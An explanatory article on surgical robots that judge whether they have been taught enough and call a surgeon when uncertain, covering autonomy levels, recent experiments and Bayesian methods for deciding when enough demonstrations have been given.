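# Surgical robots that judge whether they have learned enough and ask for help when uncertain

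## Why a surgical robot should know when to ask for help

A surgical robot that learns tasks from people can estimate how well its training has prepared it for a task, and call a surgeon when that estimate is low. Research on such robots draws on surgical engineering, machine learning and statistics. Nearly all of it takes place in simulation, on artificial organs (phantoms) or on animal tissue.

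*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical experiment, done at the University of Utah. A robot had to pull a flap of ex vivo chicken or bovine tissue (tissue no longer part of a living body) into a target shape. The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. A depth camera mapped the flap's surface, and software compared it with the target to choose the gripper's next movement. The software had been trained only on a simulated box-shaped object. If the flap's shape was unlike anything in that training, the gripper held it at a poor spot, or the target required two different movements in sequence, the software still returned a movement, and nothing in the movement itself showed that it was a guess. The robot could carry it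 out, or stop and call a person to take over the instruments. When it carried on alone, it failed in 14 of 15 such cases, after succeeding in all 20 familiar ones.

### Who moves the instruments today

Few hospital robots have to make that choice, because the surgeon controls their movements. On a da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console and moves the instruments directly, an arrangement called teleoperation. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* classes the da Vinci as a telemanipulation device. Researchers use a scale from 0 to 5 to describe the levels of autonomy between teleoperation and a robot that operates alone. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied one version of the scale to 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2023.

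| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | There is no robot | Operates by hand | Outside the review |
| 1, robot assistance | Steadies or constrains the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement, continuously | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | Selects the action and supplies its settings | 4 |
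| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for this patient and carries out the approved one | Chooses or revises the plan | 3 |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Selects the plan, adjusts it during the operation, and may call the surgeon when its uncertainty passes the safe limit | Approves the plan and supervises | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Plans and operates alone, whatever happens | May step in, though the robot never needs it | 0 |

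The scale first includes asking for help at level 4. A level 4 robot must also be able to finish the procedure if the surgeon does not step in, which most research on asking for help does not attempt. The Utah robot handles one task and relies on a person to finish that task after the robot asks for help.

Researchers apply the scale less consistently than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues put robots that mill bone for a joint implant at level 3, while Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put the same kind of machine at level 4, along with the lasers that reshape the cornea. In both accounts, the surgeon approves a plan and the machine then removes tissue under supervision. Gumbs and colleagues point out that this autonomy is programmed, not learned. Programming suits bone, which holds its shape while the robot cuts it. Soft tissue stretches, slides and folds when an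 instrument touches it, so researchers who want to automate work on soft tissue have turned to learning. So far, machine-learning features have been reported to the FDA for only two of the 49 cleared robots, and those features help with tasks such as steering the camera and taking measurements.

### Learning a task, and being unsure of it

A robot's *policy* is the learned rule that turns what it senses into its next movement. For lifting a gallbladder, a policy might take in the camera image and the positions of two instruments and output a small movement for each instrument several times a second. A *demonstration* is a recording of a surgeon doing the task that includes both the camera's view and the surgeon's movements. In *learning from demonstration*, a computer adjusts the policy until its movements closely match the surgeon's for the same views. The match is never perfect, and small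 errors can carry the robot into positions that no surgeon recorded, where its errors grow.

Policies can also learn without a teacher. In the Utah experiment, a simulator moved a gripper at random and recorded the resulting shape, and the policy learned to infer the movement from the shape. A robot has the same trouble with unfamiliar tissue whether or not its policy had a teacher.

A situation is *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the situations in the training data. Suppose a policy has learned from recordings of healthy gallbladders and is then used on an inflamed one that has stuck to the liver. The policy has no relevant examples, so its output is an extrapolation. That output may still be right, because "out-of-distribution" describes only how the case compares with the training data. A robot can also fail on a case much like those it was trained on.

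The inflamed gallbladder produces *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. Twenty recordings of surgeons freeing inflamed gallbladders would reduce it. But if an artery runs beneath a layer of fat and the camera image is the same whether the artery lies to the left or to the right, a thousand more recordings through the same camera would leave the policy just as unsure. That uncertainty is irreducible unless someone adds another sensor, such as ultrasound. A cautious robot might call the surgeon in both cases, but further teaching afterwards can resolve only the uncertainty about inflammation.

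### Why surgery in particular

Many robots do useful work without estimating their own competence. If a warehouse robot drops a box, someone can pick it up. But if a surgical robot tears a bile duct, its next movement cannot undo the harm, so a warning helps only if it comes before the failure. Thompson and colleagues aimed for their system to cede control before any harm occurs.

Patients also differ in their diseases and in the shape and stiffness of their tissue, so a robot will keep meeting cases that its training lacked. A very large training set would reduce this problem, but surgery doesn't have one. According to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review by clinicians and engineers, surgical AI models typically learn from dozens of cases, and the data that hospitals hold come mostly from before or after the operation. From the operation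 itself, hospitals mainly keep the view through the endoscope. They usually don't keep the surgeon's movements, which a policy needs most. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a US sample of hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019 in which surgeons did three quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations with hand-held instruments, which record no motion.

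Other robots make up for limited data by trial and error, but a surgical robot would have to make its errors on patients. It can practise in simulation, but simulated tissue does not deform exactly like real tissue, and Thompson and colleagues consider this difference especially hard to eliminate for the kinds of handling that surgery involves. A surgical policy will therefore probably still have gaps when the robot starts operating, and a person or a machine has to notice them during surgery.

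A surgeon could watch throughout and take over when the robot looks likely to err. This arrangement is called *human-gated* because the person decides when to take control, whereas in a *robot-gated* system the robot decides. Human gating requires the surgeon to pay continuous attention and accurately predict what the robot will do next. It also fits poorly with the most common argument for autonomous surgery, which is that there are too few surgeons.

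Engineers in the field make that argument most often. Thompson and colleagues open their paper with it, and Robert Webster, an engineer at Vanderbilt University, says in the university's *Quest to develop fully autonomous surgical robot attracts award* that fully autonomous robots will address a worldwide shortage of surgeons and make routine procedures cheaper. Webster leads a project to build such a robot and co-founded a company that makes surgical robots, so he has an interest in promoting them. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, argues instead that an autonomous robot could bring stroke treatment to patients wherever they live.

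*Evolving surgical teams* puts the worldwide gap at about 143 million operations a year. Operating theatres, anaesthetists and money are also in short supply, and a costly robot would provide none of them. Automation also saves hardly any of a surgeon's time if the surgeon must watch one robot for the whole operation. It can help close the gap only if the surgeon can safely attend to something else until the robot calls for help, so both the economic case and the safety case depend on the robot calling reliably.

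### Two questions and two kinds of error

A robot can put two different questions to itself, and research on them has gone in different directions.

During training, the robot asks *Have I been taught enough?* It must judge whether the demonstrations so far show what the surgeon wants clearly enough for its policy as a whole to perform the task acceptably. If not, it needs more demonstrations, which it can get without keeping a patient waiting. A robot that stops training too early will be deployed with a poor policy, but continuing longer than necessary wastes the demonstrators' time.

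The robot asks *Can I do this now?* during the task itself, about the flap of tissue under the camera. It must answer within a few seconds, and sometimes within a fraction of a second. If the answer is no, a surgeon takes over.

Whether a surgical robot has learned enough and whether it needs help with a particular patient are separate questions. A well-trained robot can still encounter anatomy unlike anything in its training, while one with little training may be able to handle easy cases if it can tell which ones they are.

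Thompson and colleagues distinguish two ways a robot can misjudge whether it can currently do a task. In a *missed failure* (their "false negative"), the robot does not ask for help and then fails. In a *false alarm* (their "false positive"), it asks for help although it would have succeeded alone. The robot judges correctly when it asks for help before a failure that would have happened, or when it carries on alone and succeeds.

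In surgery, a missed failure is clearly worse than a false alarm. A robot could avoid missed failures by asking for help every time, but the surgeon would then be teleoperating it, with the extra step of answering its requests. False alarms also do harm, because the surgeon who answers one may be turning away from another patient or another robot. Thompson and colleagues therefore count the chance of a failure elsewhere as part of the harm of a false alarm. How many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed failure depends on the operation and on what else the surgeon has to do.

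Classifying an outcome is harder than these definitions suggest, because once a surgeon takes over, nobody can see what the robot would have done. In experiments on dead tissue, researchers can let the robot continue and see whether it fails, but they cannot do this when operating on a patient.

### A project that aims at full autonomy by way of asking

Much of the surgical work on these questions comes from Autonomy at a Less Invasive Scale in Surgery (ALISS), the project that Webster leads. ARPA-H has awarded it up to about $12 million. Vanderbilt heads the team, which includes the University of Utah, Johns Hopkins University, the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, and Virtuoso Surgical, which Webster co-founded.

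Its robot, the Virtuoso, is about the size of a needle and works through curved tubes that slide and turn inside one another, so it can bend to reach places that ordinary endoscopes reach poorly. ARPA-H's summary, *ALISS*, lists seven core tasks: retraction (holding tissue aside), resection (cutting it out), hemostasis (stopping bleeding), proprioception (sensing the robot's own position), debridement (clearing away dead or damaged tissue), palpation (feeling tissue) and suturing. A higher layer of logic describes a procedure as a sequence of these tasks and moves the robot from one to the next. The robot is to judge whether the current task is complete, estimate its own uncertainty, and request a surgeon when that uncertainty is high.

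The announced goal is to build, within three years, a robot that removes tumours from the trachea and the prostate without a surgeon intervening, at first under simulated conditions. That is at or near level 5 on the scale of autonomy, where a robot never needs to ask for help. Yet the Utah members, Alan Kuntz, Daniel Brown and Tucker Hermans, plan a robot that can ask for it. In the University of Utah's announcement, Kuntz describes a robot "knowing what it doesn't know", which can seek a surgeon's input, ask for clarification or hand over the task.

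The plan reconciles the two by treating requests for help as a temporary stage. At one milestone, the robot states where it thinks it should cut and how much tissue it plans to remove, and a surgeon confirms or corrects the proposal. The team trains the robot on these answers until it no longer needs them. It is an open question whether the requests would ever stop entirely. If patients keep having anatomy that is new to the robot, a robot that has stopped asking may only have become overconfident.

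So far the project's results are well short of its goal. In *A Supervised Autonomous Resection and Retraction Framework for Transurethral Enucleation*, Webster, Krieger and Kuntz (2025) combined a planner that works from CT scans with a learned policy for holding tissue aside. In prostate phantoms, the two-armed Virtuoso removed 97.1% of the volume the plan marked for removal. They call this a feasibility study and describe the system as semi-autonomous. In May 2025 a team also used the Virtuoso to remove 11 bladder tumours from six people, according to Vanderbilt University's *Surgical robotics pioneer Robert Webster guides life-saving ideas into reality* (2026). Surgeons teleoperate the device in such procedures, so those operations are evidence about the hardware but not its autonomy.

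### Autonomous surgery by late 2026

In hospitals, surgeons still perform the operations. Nordqvist (2026) surveyed the field in September 2026 in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* and found that autonomous surgery on soft tissue was still preclinical. In the best-known result in soft-tissue autonomy, a Johns Hopkins robot called SRT-H carried out a 17-step part of gallbladder removal on all eight organs tested, but the organs were ex vivo (outside a living body).

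Tumour removal is at a similar stage. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) traces autonomous work on soft-tissue tumours back to 2016, when a dVRK found rubber tumours in silicone pads and removed them. Most later systems cut into the surface of phantoms, pig tongues or pig livers, and only three studies before this one had removed a complete tumour mass.

Headlines can make surgical robots sound more autonomous than they are. Surgeons operated the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs in July 2026, according to Cockerill's *World First* (2026). Even well-funded plans leave autonomous surgery on patients for later. ARPA-H has committed up to $175.3 million to a separate programme on autonomous robots for stroke. Its five-year target is a fully autonomous intervention in realistic models, animals or human cadavers, according to Endovascular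 Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026).

Robots have done some autonomous work in living animals. One system joined segments of intestine using hand-engineered planning and markers on the tissue, and another used policies developed in simulation for assistive jobs such as picking up gauze. The September 2026 study by Yee and colleagues went further, using a learned policy to grasp, lift and cut off the appendix of live rabbits.

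Yee and colleagues collected their demonstrations from a surgeon operating on four live rabbits with hand-held instruments. A small sensor unit on each shaft logged how the instrument turned, tilted, slid in and closed. This gave 849 usable recordings, 135 minutes in all. In most of them the surgeon rehearsed the cut with no current in the instrument, and cut through the appendix only in a final recording on each animal. The team had already compared 31 policy designs in a simulator and tried the best one on a rabbit cadaver. They retrained that design from scratch on the live recordings and ran it, on a single day, on four other live rabbits with two general-purpose robot arms.

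The robot completed the appendectomy in three of the four rabbits. In each of those three, the policy was in control for 15 to 34 seconds and went from the first approach to the electrically heated cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot at handover, before the policy had acted, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later. Three successes in four attempts fit a true success rate anywhere between roughly 30% and 95%, so the study shows that the robot can do the procedure but gives little evidence of how reliably.

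Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy, mainly because a person had to tell the robot which phase the operation had reached. The policy needs the current phase (approaching, lifting or cutting) as an input, and a separate program was meant to infer it from the video. The program's answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time on endoscope images from the live animals, which differed from its training images. The surgeon entered the phase by pressing a key instead. People had found this out-of-distribution problem earlier, when the program failed on the cadaver, but the Utah robot would have to detect such problems itself.

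Before handing over control, the surgeon also checked whether six measurements of the instruments' starting position fell within the range seen in the demonstrations. In two of the three animals in which the policy succeeded, two of the six measurements fell outside that range. A robot that refused to start whenever any measurement was out of range would have raised two false alarms in those three operations.

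The study also gives reason to doubt one natural test of whether a robot has been taught enough, which is how closely its policy predicts the surgeon's movements in demonstrations held back from training. By this test, doubling the live recordings from half the set to the whole made no difference to a policy trained from scratch, but the test had already proved unreliable. When Yee and colleagues let training alter more of the policy's vision network, its prediction error fell steadily from 0.152 to 0.142, while the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. They therefore accepted the final policy based on two other criteria, fixed in advance and measured on recordings it had not seen: whether it closed the jaws when the surgeon did, and how often it would have fired the current at the wrong moment.

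## Deciding when there have been enough demonstrations

Prediction error is a poor test of whether a robot has learned enough because it measures how closely a policy copies the surgeon, not how well the task turns out. Two policies can both differ from the surgeon's movements by half a millimetre, with one error harmless and the other towards an artery. Distinguishing them requires a score for outcomes, but surgeons demonstrate the task without providing one or explaining their reasons.

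In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024), the robot uses the demonstrations so far to infer which reward functions (scores for states or outcomes) the demonstrator might have had in mind, and estimates how well its own policy would do under each. *Regret* is how far the robot's policy falls short of the best policy, judged by the demonstrator's reward function. The robot reaches *demonstration sufficiency* when, given what it has seen, the probability that its regret is no more than a limit ε is at least α. Until then, it keeps asking for another demonstration. The user chooses both ε and α, and α is usually 95%. Trinh, Chen and Brown tested the method in simulated navigation, driving and landing tasks, none of them surgical.

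### Inferring what the demonstrator wants

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well on it. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a single demonstration in which a person places a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup. If someone then moves the cup, a robot that has settled on one explanation will be guessing where the vase should go.

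Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping all the explanations and giving each a probability. Before the first demonstration, the robot holds a prior distribution over reward functions, and Trinh and colleagues make it uniform, so that every reward function starts out equally likely. Each demonstrated action then raises the probability of the reward functions under which that action was a good choice. The formula for a set of demonstrations D, made up of states s and the actions a that the person took in them, is

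P(D | R) = ∏ [ exp(β · Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b; R)) ]

The product runs over all the demonstrated pairs, and the sum runs over every action b that the person could have taken in that state. Q(s, a; R) is the total future reward, under reward function R, of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. β measures how reliable the demonstrator is. The formula models a demonstrator who acts at random when β = 0 and comes closer to never making a mistake as β grows. Multiplying P(D | R) by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior, which is the probability of each reward function given the demonstrations.

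Suppose a robot is comparing two explanations of how a surgeon dissects. Under "speed", going straight past a vessel is worth 1 and going round it is worth 0, and under "caution" the values are swapped. The surgeon goes round. With β = 1, that choice has a probability of 0.73 under caution and 0.27 under speed, so a robot that started with equal probabilities now gives caution 73%. A second detour raises this to 88%. With β = 5, one detour raises it to 99%. That is efficient if the surgeon meant to go round, but if the instrument slipped, an accident has made the robot almost certain that caution is the right explanation.

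In practice, there are many more than two possible reward functions. Trinh and colleagues treat each as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a state such as the type of terrain or whether there has been a collision. For tissue, the features might include the distance to a vessel and the force on the grasper. The weights can take any values, so a computer cannot list every combination. Instead, it samples them using a random walk called Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, the computer proposes a small change to the current weights, and it is more likely to accept the change if the new weights explain the demonstrations better. A long enough walk visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

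### From a range of reward functions to a yes or no

The robot's working policy is the best one for the single most probable reward function. The test then asks how that policy would fare if a different reward function from the sample turned out to be the true one. For each sampled reward function, the computer finds the best possible policy and calculates the average score of three policies: the best one, the robot's, and one that moves at random. *Normalised regret* is

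(best − robot) / (best − random)

Normalised regret is 0 for a policy as good as the best one and 1 for a policy no better than random. If the best policy scores 10, the random policy 0 and the robot's policy 8, the robot's normalised regret is 2/10, or 0.2.

Dividing by that gap makes ε meaningful because reward functions have no natural units. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best behaviour the same but raises the raw shortfall from 2 to 20. Brown, Cui and Niekum had earlier suggested dividing by the best score alone, which corrects for multiplying the rewards but not for adding a constant to them. If a constant bonus lifts the three scores to 100, 98 and 90, their version of regret falls from 0.2 to 0.02, although the robot has not changed. Dividing by the gap between the best and random scores still gives 0.2.

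A sample of 100 reward functions yields 100 regrets. Their average can be low even when some of them are high, so the robot uses the 95% *value-at-risk*, the level that regret has a 95% probability of staying at or below under the posterior. If this level is under ε, the robot judges that it has had enough demonstrations.

A sample only estimates this quantile, though, and the estimate can come out too low. Putting the 100 regrets in ascending order and reading off the 95th would give a figure above the true quantile only 38% of the time. The robot therefore reads further up the list. Each independent sample has a 95% chance of falling below the true quantile, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a heavily weighted coin. The 99th value is too low only if at least 99 of the 100 samples fall below the quantile, which has a probability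 of 3.7%. For the 98th value the probability is about 12%. The 99th value is therefore the lowest that gives an upper bound with 95% confidence. (The compact formula in Trinh and colleagues' main text yields 98, one place below what their own derivation requires, while the pseudocode in their appendix yields 99.)

With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest sampled regret is not a 95% confidence upper bound on the 95th percentile of regret. The largest of n samples falls below that percentile with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops under 5% at n = 59.

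This arithmetic assumes independent samples, but each set of weights in the random walk is a small step from the one before, so neighbouring samples carry much of the same information. If 100 correlated samples are worth only 50 independent ones, they fall short of the 59 needed and the stated confidence is too high. Longer walks and keeping only widely spaced samples reduce the problem but require more computing. Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior, and with rewards kept within suitable limits, their walk settles in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states. That is reassuring for a grid of 25 squares but is little help with tissue, which has too many possible shapes to count.

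The bound comes from Brown and Niekum (2017), who used it to judge finished policies in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples shows why it helps to reason about aims. After a single demonstration of safe driving, in which the car changed lanes at random, they compared three ready-made policies. One avoided other cars but preferred the right lane, another ignored other cars, and the last tried to hit them. Because the safe policy kept to the right, it ranked last on a measure based on how often each policy visited the same lanes and situations as the demonstrator. The value-at-risk bound ranked the three correctly. In a separate paper on safety in learning from demonstration, Brown and Niekum named the stopping problem as one of three problems that a risk-aware method should address.

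### How well the test knew when to stop

Trinh and colleagues ran the test in four simulated domains. In a gridworld, the robot had to learn which of four kinds of terrain to avoid on the way to a goal. In a driving task, it had to learn how to treat lanes, traffic and the edges of the road. The other two tasks, landing a spacecraft and steering smoothly to a target around a pit of lava, had continuous states. A demonstration was one correct action in one state in the gridworld and driving task, but a whole trajectory in the other two, so the number of demonstrations can't be compared across all four domains.

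They compared the test with two simpler rules adapted from supervised learning. Under the convergence rule, the robot stops when its policy has not changed for a set number of demonstrations in a row. Under the validation rule, it holds back every third to seventh demonstration and stops when its policy chooses the demonstrated action in every held-back case.

Accuracy was measured with the F1 score, TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)). TP counts the times the robot declared that it had enough demonstrations and its true regret was within the limit. FP counts declarations made too early, and FN counts the times it kept asking when its policy was good enough. A perfect score is 1. With limits on regret from 0.1 to 0.5, the value-at-risk test scored close to 1.00 in the gridworld and driving tasks and stayed high in the two continuous tasks. It was significantly more accurate than the convergence rule,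 under which the robot's policy often stopped changing only because successive demonstrations repeated the same information. It was not significantly more accurate than the validation rule, but that rule needed many more demonstrations, at least a third more in the gridworld and driving tasks. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the value-at-risk test in the gridworld and driving tasks, but more in the continuous ones.

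F1 gives equal weight to stopping too early and requesting an unneeded demonstration. Nine correct stops and one premature stop score 0.95, and so do nine correct stops and one unneeded request. In surgery, stopping too early is much worse, so the rate of premature stops alone would be a better guide.

Earlier guarantees required impractical numbers of demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues calculated how many demonstrations two older bounds require on the same gridworlds at 95% confidence. Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 64,963 for a regret limit of 0.5, and Syed and Schapire's requires 3.65 million for a limit of 0.1. The value-at-risk test needed demonstrations in only a fraction of the states in a small grid. However, the older bounds hold for every possible weighting of the features, including weightings that the demonstrations make very unlikely, and they do not depend on β. The newer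 bound needs fewer demonstrations because it relies on the prior and the model of the demonstrator, and if either is wrong, the confidence figure is wrong too.

When Trinh and colleagues mixed in suboptimal demonstrations, the robot's judgements stayed more than 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The rate of premature stops passed 5% sooner, when about 20% were suboptimal. The number of demonstrations the robot requested showed no clear trend as the noise increased, so it did not compensate for a worse teacher by asking for more. Brown and Niekum had found the same weakness by varying β, which sets how much the robot trusts the demonstrator. Their simulated demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time. With β from just above 1 up to 10, the robot's upper bound on its regret was nearly always correct, but at β = 50 the robot treated the random actions as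 deliberate and often underestimated its regret.

### People as teachers

Eleven people recruited on a university campus then taught the robot by clicking through the gridworld and driving tasks. Each did six rounds, one for each pairing of task and stopping rule, without knowing which rule was in use. The regret limit was 0.3. After each round, they saw the learned policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched what they intended.

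| Stopping rule | Gridworld: share of states shown | Gridworld: rating | Driving: share of states shown | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk test | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Convergence | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Validation | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

Participants gave fewer demonstrations in both tasks, and the reduction was statistically significant in each. Their ratings did not differ significantly, though with 11 participants only a large difference could have reached significance. People seem to have taught the robot with less than half the effort and been about as satisfied with the result.

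Participants also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers had at the same limit. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose instructive examples, whereas the simulated teachers picked states at random. People were also less consistent. In the gridworld, 14% of their demonstrations were suboptimal, as were 8% in the driving task, where they departed from reward functions they had written themselves. Like these participants, a surgeon would probably choose to demonstrate the hard parts and sometimes demonstrate them imperfectly.

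### Letting the robot choose the example

A robot that can estimate its regret can also estimate where the regret comes from and ask for a demonstration there, which is called an *active query*. Brown, Cui and Niekum calculated the value-at-risk for each state and had the robot ask for the correct action in the state where it was highest. In the gridworld and driving tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that active queries reduced the share of states the demonstrator had to show by about 13%, with no loss of accuracy. They did not test active queries in the continuous tasks.

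A saving of 13% is modest, probably because random states in these small worlds were already informative. Brown and colleagues got a much larger saving when they built a gridworld with a barrier and judged the robot by its worst starting state. In that test, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the loss close to zero. Surgery seems closer to the second case, since a few rare situations may account for most of the danger.

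In another version of active queries, the demonstrator does not have to act. The robot starts from its riskiest state, shows what it would do, and asks the person to mark which parts are good and which are bad. This is attractive for surgery because a surgeon could review a simulated cut without anyone having to recreate the anatomy on the bench. Brown and colleagues also had a robot learn where to place a vase and a spoon on a cluttered table. For that task, they expressed the limit as the distance between where the robot would put the object and where the person would. A limit in millimetres would mean more to a surgeon than one expressed as a fraction of the gap to a random policy.

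*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state with high regret can be the wrong place to ask for help, because a state's regret includes everything that happens afterwards. If a robot approaches the gallbladder correctly but will later clip the wrong duct, regret is already high during the approach, yet asking the surgeon which way to move there teaches the robot nothing. The paper's method instead starts a full demonstration where it is expected to reveal most about which of the policy's choices are wrong. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues proved a bound on the expected number of demonstrations the method needs, which earlier methods for imperfect demonstrators lacked. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, a known β and known dynamics, and the experiments were again in gridworlds.

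### Beating a policy that already exists

When a robot already has a safe but mediocre policy that teaching is meant to improve, Trinh and colleagues replace regret with the percentage improvement over that baseline, (robot − baseline) / baseline. If the old policy scores 5 and the new one 8, the improvement is 60%. The robot again calculates this for every sampled reward function and sorts the results, but now it takes a cautious lower bound from the bottom of the list. It stops when that bound exceeds the improvement the user asked for.

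F1 scores in simulation ranged from 0.95 to 1.00 for required improvements of 20% to 60%. They fell slightly in the gridworld and driving tasks as the requirement rose, because the cautious bound made the robot keep asking for demonstrations after it was good enough. This test doesn't require comparison with a perfect surgeon or a random one, and hospitals might find it natural when they update a robot already in service. But it divides by the baseline's score, which works only if that score is positive. This is a problem for surgery, where a reward function made up mainly of penalties for damage gives negative scores. A policy that improved from −5 to +5, for example, would be rated 200% worse.

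### What soft tissue does to the assumptions

No published work appears to have applied the sufficiency test to a surgical robot. Brown's list of publications, which runs into 2026, includes several papers on surgical robots, but those on uncertainty concern what the robot senses and how it moves during a task. According to Trinh and colleagues, the test assumes that the robot uses the same features as the demonstrator, can translate the demonstrator's states and actions into its own, and can compute good policies. The test also assumes that the demonstrator behaves as the likelihood formula models. These assumptions all hold in a gridworld because the experimenters built it to satisfy them.

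Missing features are the most serious problem, because the test cannot detect them. In the gridworld, the robot already knows the four kinds of terrain and only has to learn their weights. A surgeon freeing a gallbladder attends to the tension in the tissue, its colour, the faint plane between two layers, and probably to cues that no one has written down. If closeness to the bile duct is not one of the robot's features, none of its sampled reward functions will penalise it. The policy may score very well under all of them, which would make the value-at-risk low. More demonstrations will not help, because the robot cannot represent what they show about the duct.

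The closest surgical work to the sufficiency test comes from the same Utah group. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) also describes teaching a robot a reward function, in this case for finding the point where a flap of tissue is attached and burning through it. The group generated imperfect trajectories with a computer, ranked pairs of them, and trained a single reward function to agree with the rankings. The features came from a network that had learned to compress a depth camera's view of simulated tissue into 256 numbers. The resulting policy succeeded in about 80% of runs with a simulated dVRK, and in five of seven trials on ex vivo bovine muscle with a KUKA LBR Med, a robot arm made for medical use.

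In both failures the instrument stopped just short of the attachment point. Karimi and colleagues found that the network had reconstructed the tissue poorly both times because the tissue's shape was unlike the shapes in its training data. A sufficiency test during training would not have caught this, because it would have calculated regret over simulated tissue using the same 256 numbers, and the robot could have passed. Catching it would require a separate check, during the operation, of whether the features still describe the tissue in front of the camera.

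The likelihood formula relies on assumptions about surgeons that are only roughly true. It assumes that errors are random and that serious ones are rarer than minor ones, but a surgeon may depart from the ideal systematically, because of a habit from training or because a route suits the right hand. Repeated demonstrations would make the robot more confident that such a pattern is part of the goal. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert acts the same way whenever a state recurs, regardless of what happened before. But a surgeon who has just met unexpected bleeding is likely to become more careful. When demonstrations from several surgeons are pooled, the surgeons may want different things, and a single reward function fitted to all of them may not describe any of them. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating β for each demonstrator in a calibration session before teaching starts,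 which would help with differences in skill but not in aim.

Planning is the most visible obstacle, because the test has to find the best policy for every sampled reward function after each new demonstration. Brown and Niekum list this repeated planning as one of the main drawbacks of their approach. The calculation is routine in a small grid, but for soft tissue it means training a policy in a simulator of deformable material. Karimi and colleagues ran 450 simulated robots in parallel to train a policy for one reward function. With the minimum of 59 samples, ten demonstrations would require 590 such training runs, plus those the random walk needs to evaluate its proposals. Starting each run from the previous solution, as Ramachandran and Amir do for finite problems, would save much of this computation.

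Even with unlimited computing, the simulator would still have errors. *Autonomous Soft Tissue Retraction Using Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observed that surgical task learning had mostly dealt with rigid objects, and presented its simulated soft tissue retraction as a proof of concept. The bound accounts for uncertainty about what the surgeon wants but assumes the physics is known, so if simulated tissue stretches where real tissue would tear, a policy with tiny regret in simulation can still injure the patient.

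The measure of regret would also need changing. It averages over starting states, so a policy that is perfect in 95 anatomies out of 100 and no better than random in the other five has a normalised regret of 0.05 if each case carries equal weight. Brown and colleagues' earlier stopping rule would catch this, since it requires the value-at-risk to be below the limit in the worst state the robot can find. Using a random policy as the baseline is also a problem, because an instrument moving at random inside a patient would be catastrophic and almost anything looks good by comparison. If the best policy scores 10, the random one −1,000 and the robot's −50, normalised regret is 60/1,010, or about 0.06, so a robot that does serious harm would pass a limit of 0.1. Comparison with an existing safe policy, suitably rescaled, looks more promising for surgery.

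These objections apply most to continuous control of instruments in tissue. They apply less to decisions with a few clear options, such as which attachment point to cut next, because a team could list the relevant features with a surgeon and solve the planning problem exactly. If surgical robots come to use the sufficiency test, they may well use it first for such decisions.

### Adding data and watching success level off

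Most teams take the more direct approach of training policies on larger and larger sets of demonstrations, testing each policy on the robot, and seeing where success stops rising. This requires no reward function and no model of the surgeon. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to suture following, in which an assistant grasps the loose thread after each stitch and pulls it taut so that the surgeon can place the next one. One operator recorded 160 demonstrations by teleoperation on a low-cost arm, using a silicone pad as the tissue. The demonstrations totaled less than an hour of motion.

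The team trained four kinds of policy on 32, 64, 96, 128 and all 160 demonstrations. Two of them, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned only from these demonstrations. SmolVLA and π₀ build on large models already trained on other data to interpret images and language. Each of the 20 policies had 20 attempts at grasping a thread that a person held still, for a total of 400 trials on the robot. With all 160 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 50% of attempts, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA in 65%, and π₀ in 75%. The first three generally improved with more demonstrations. π₀ reached 65% with only 64 demonstrations and then stayed between 65% and 75%.

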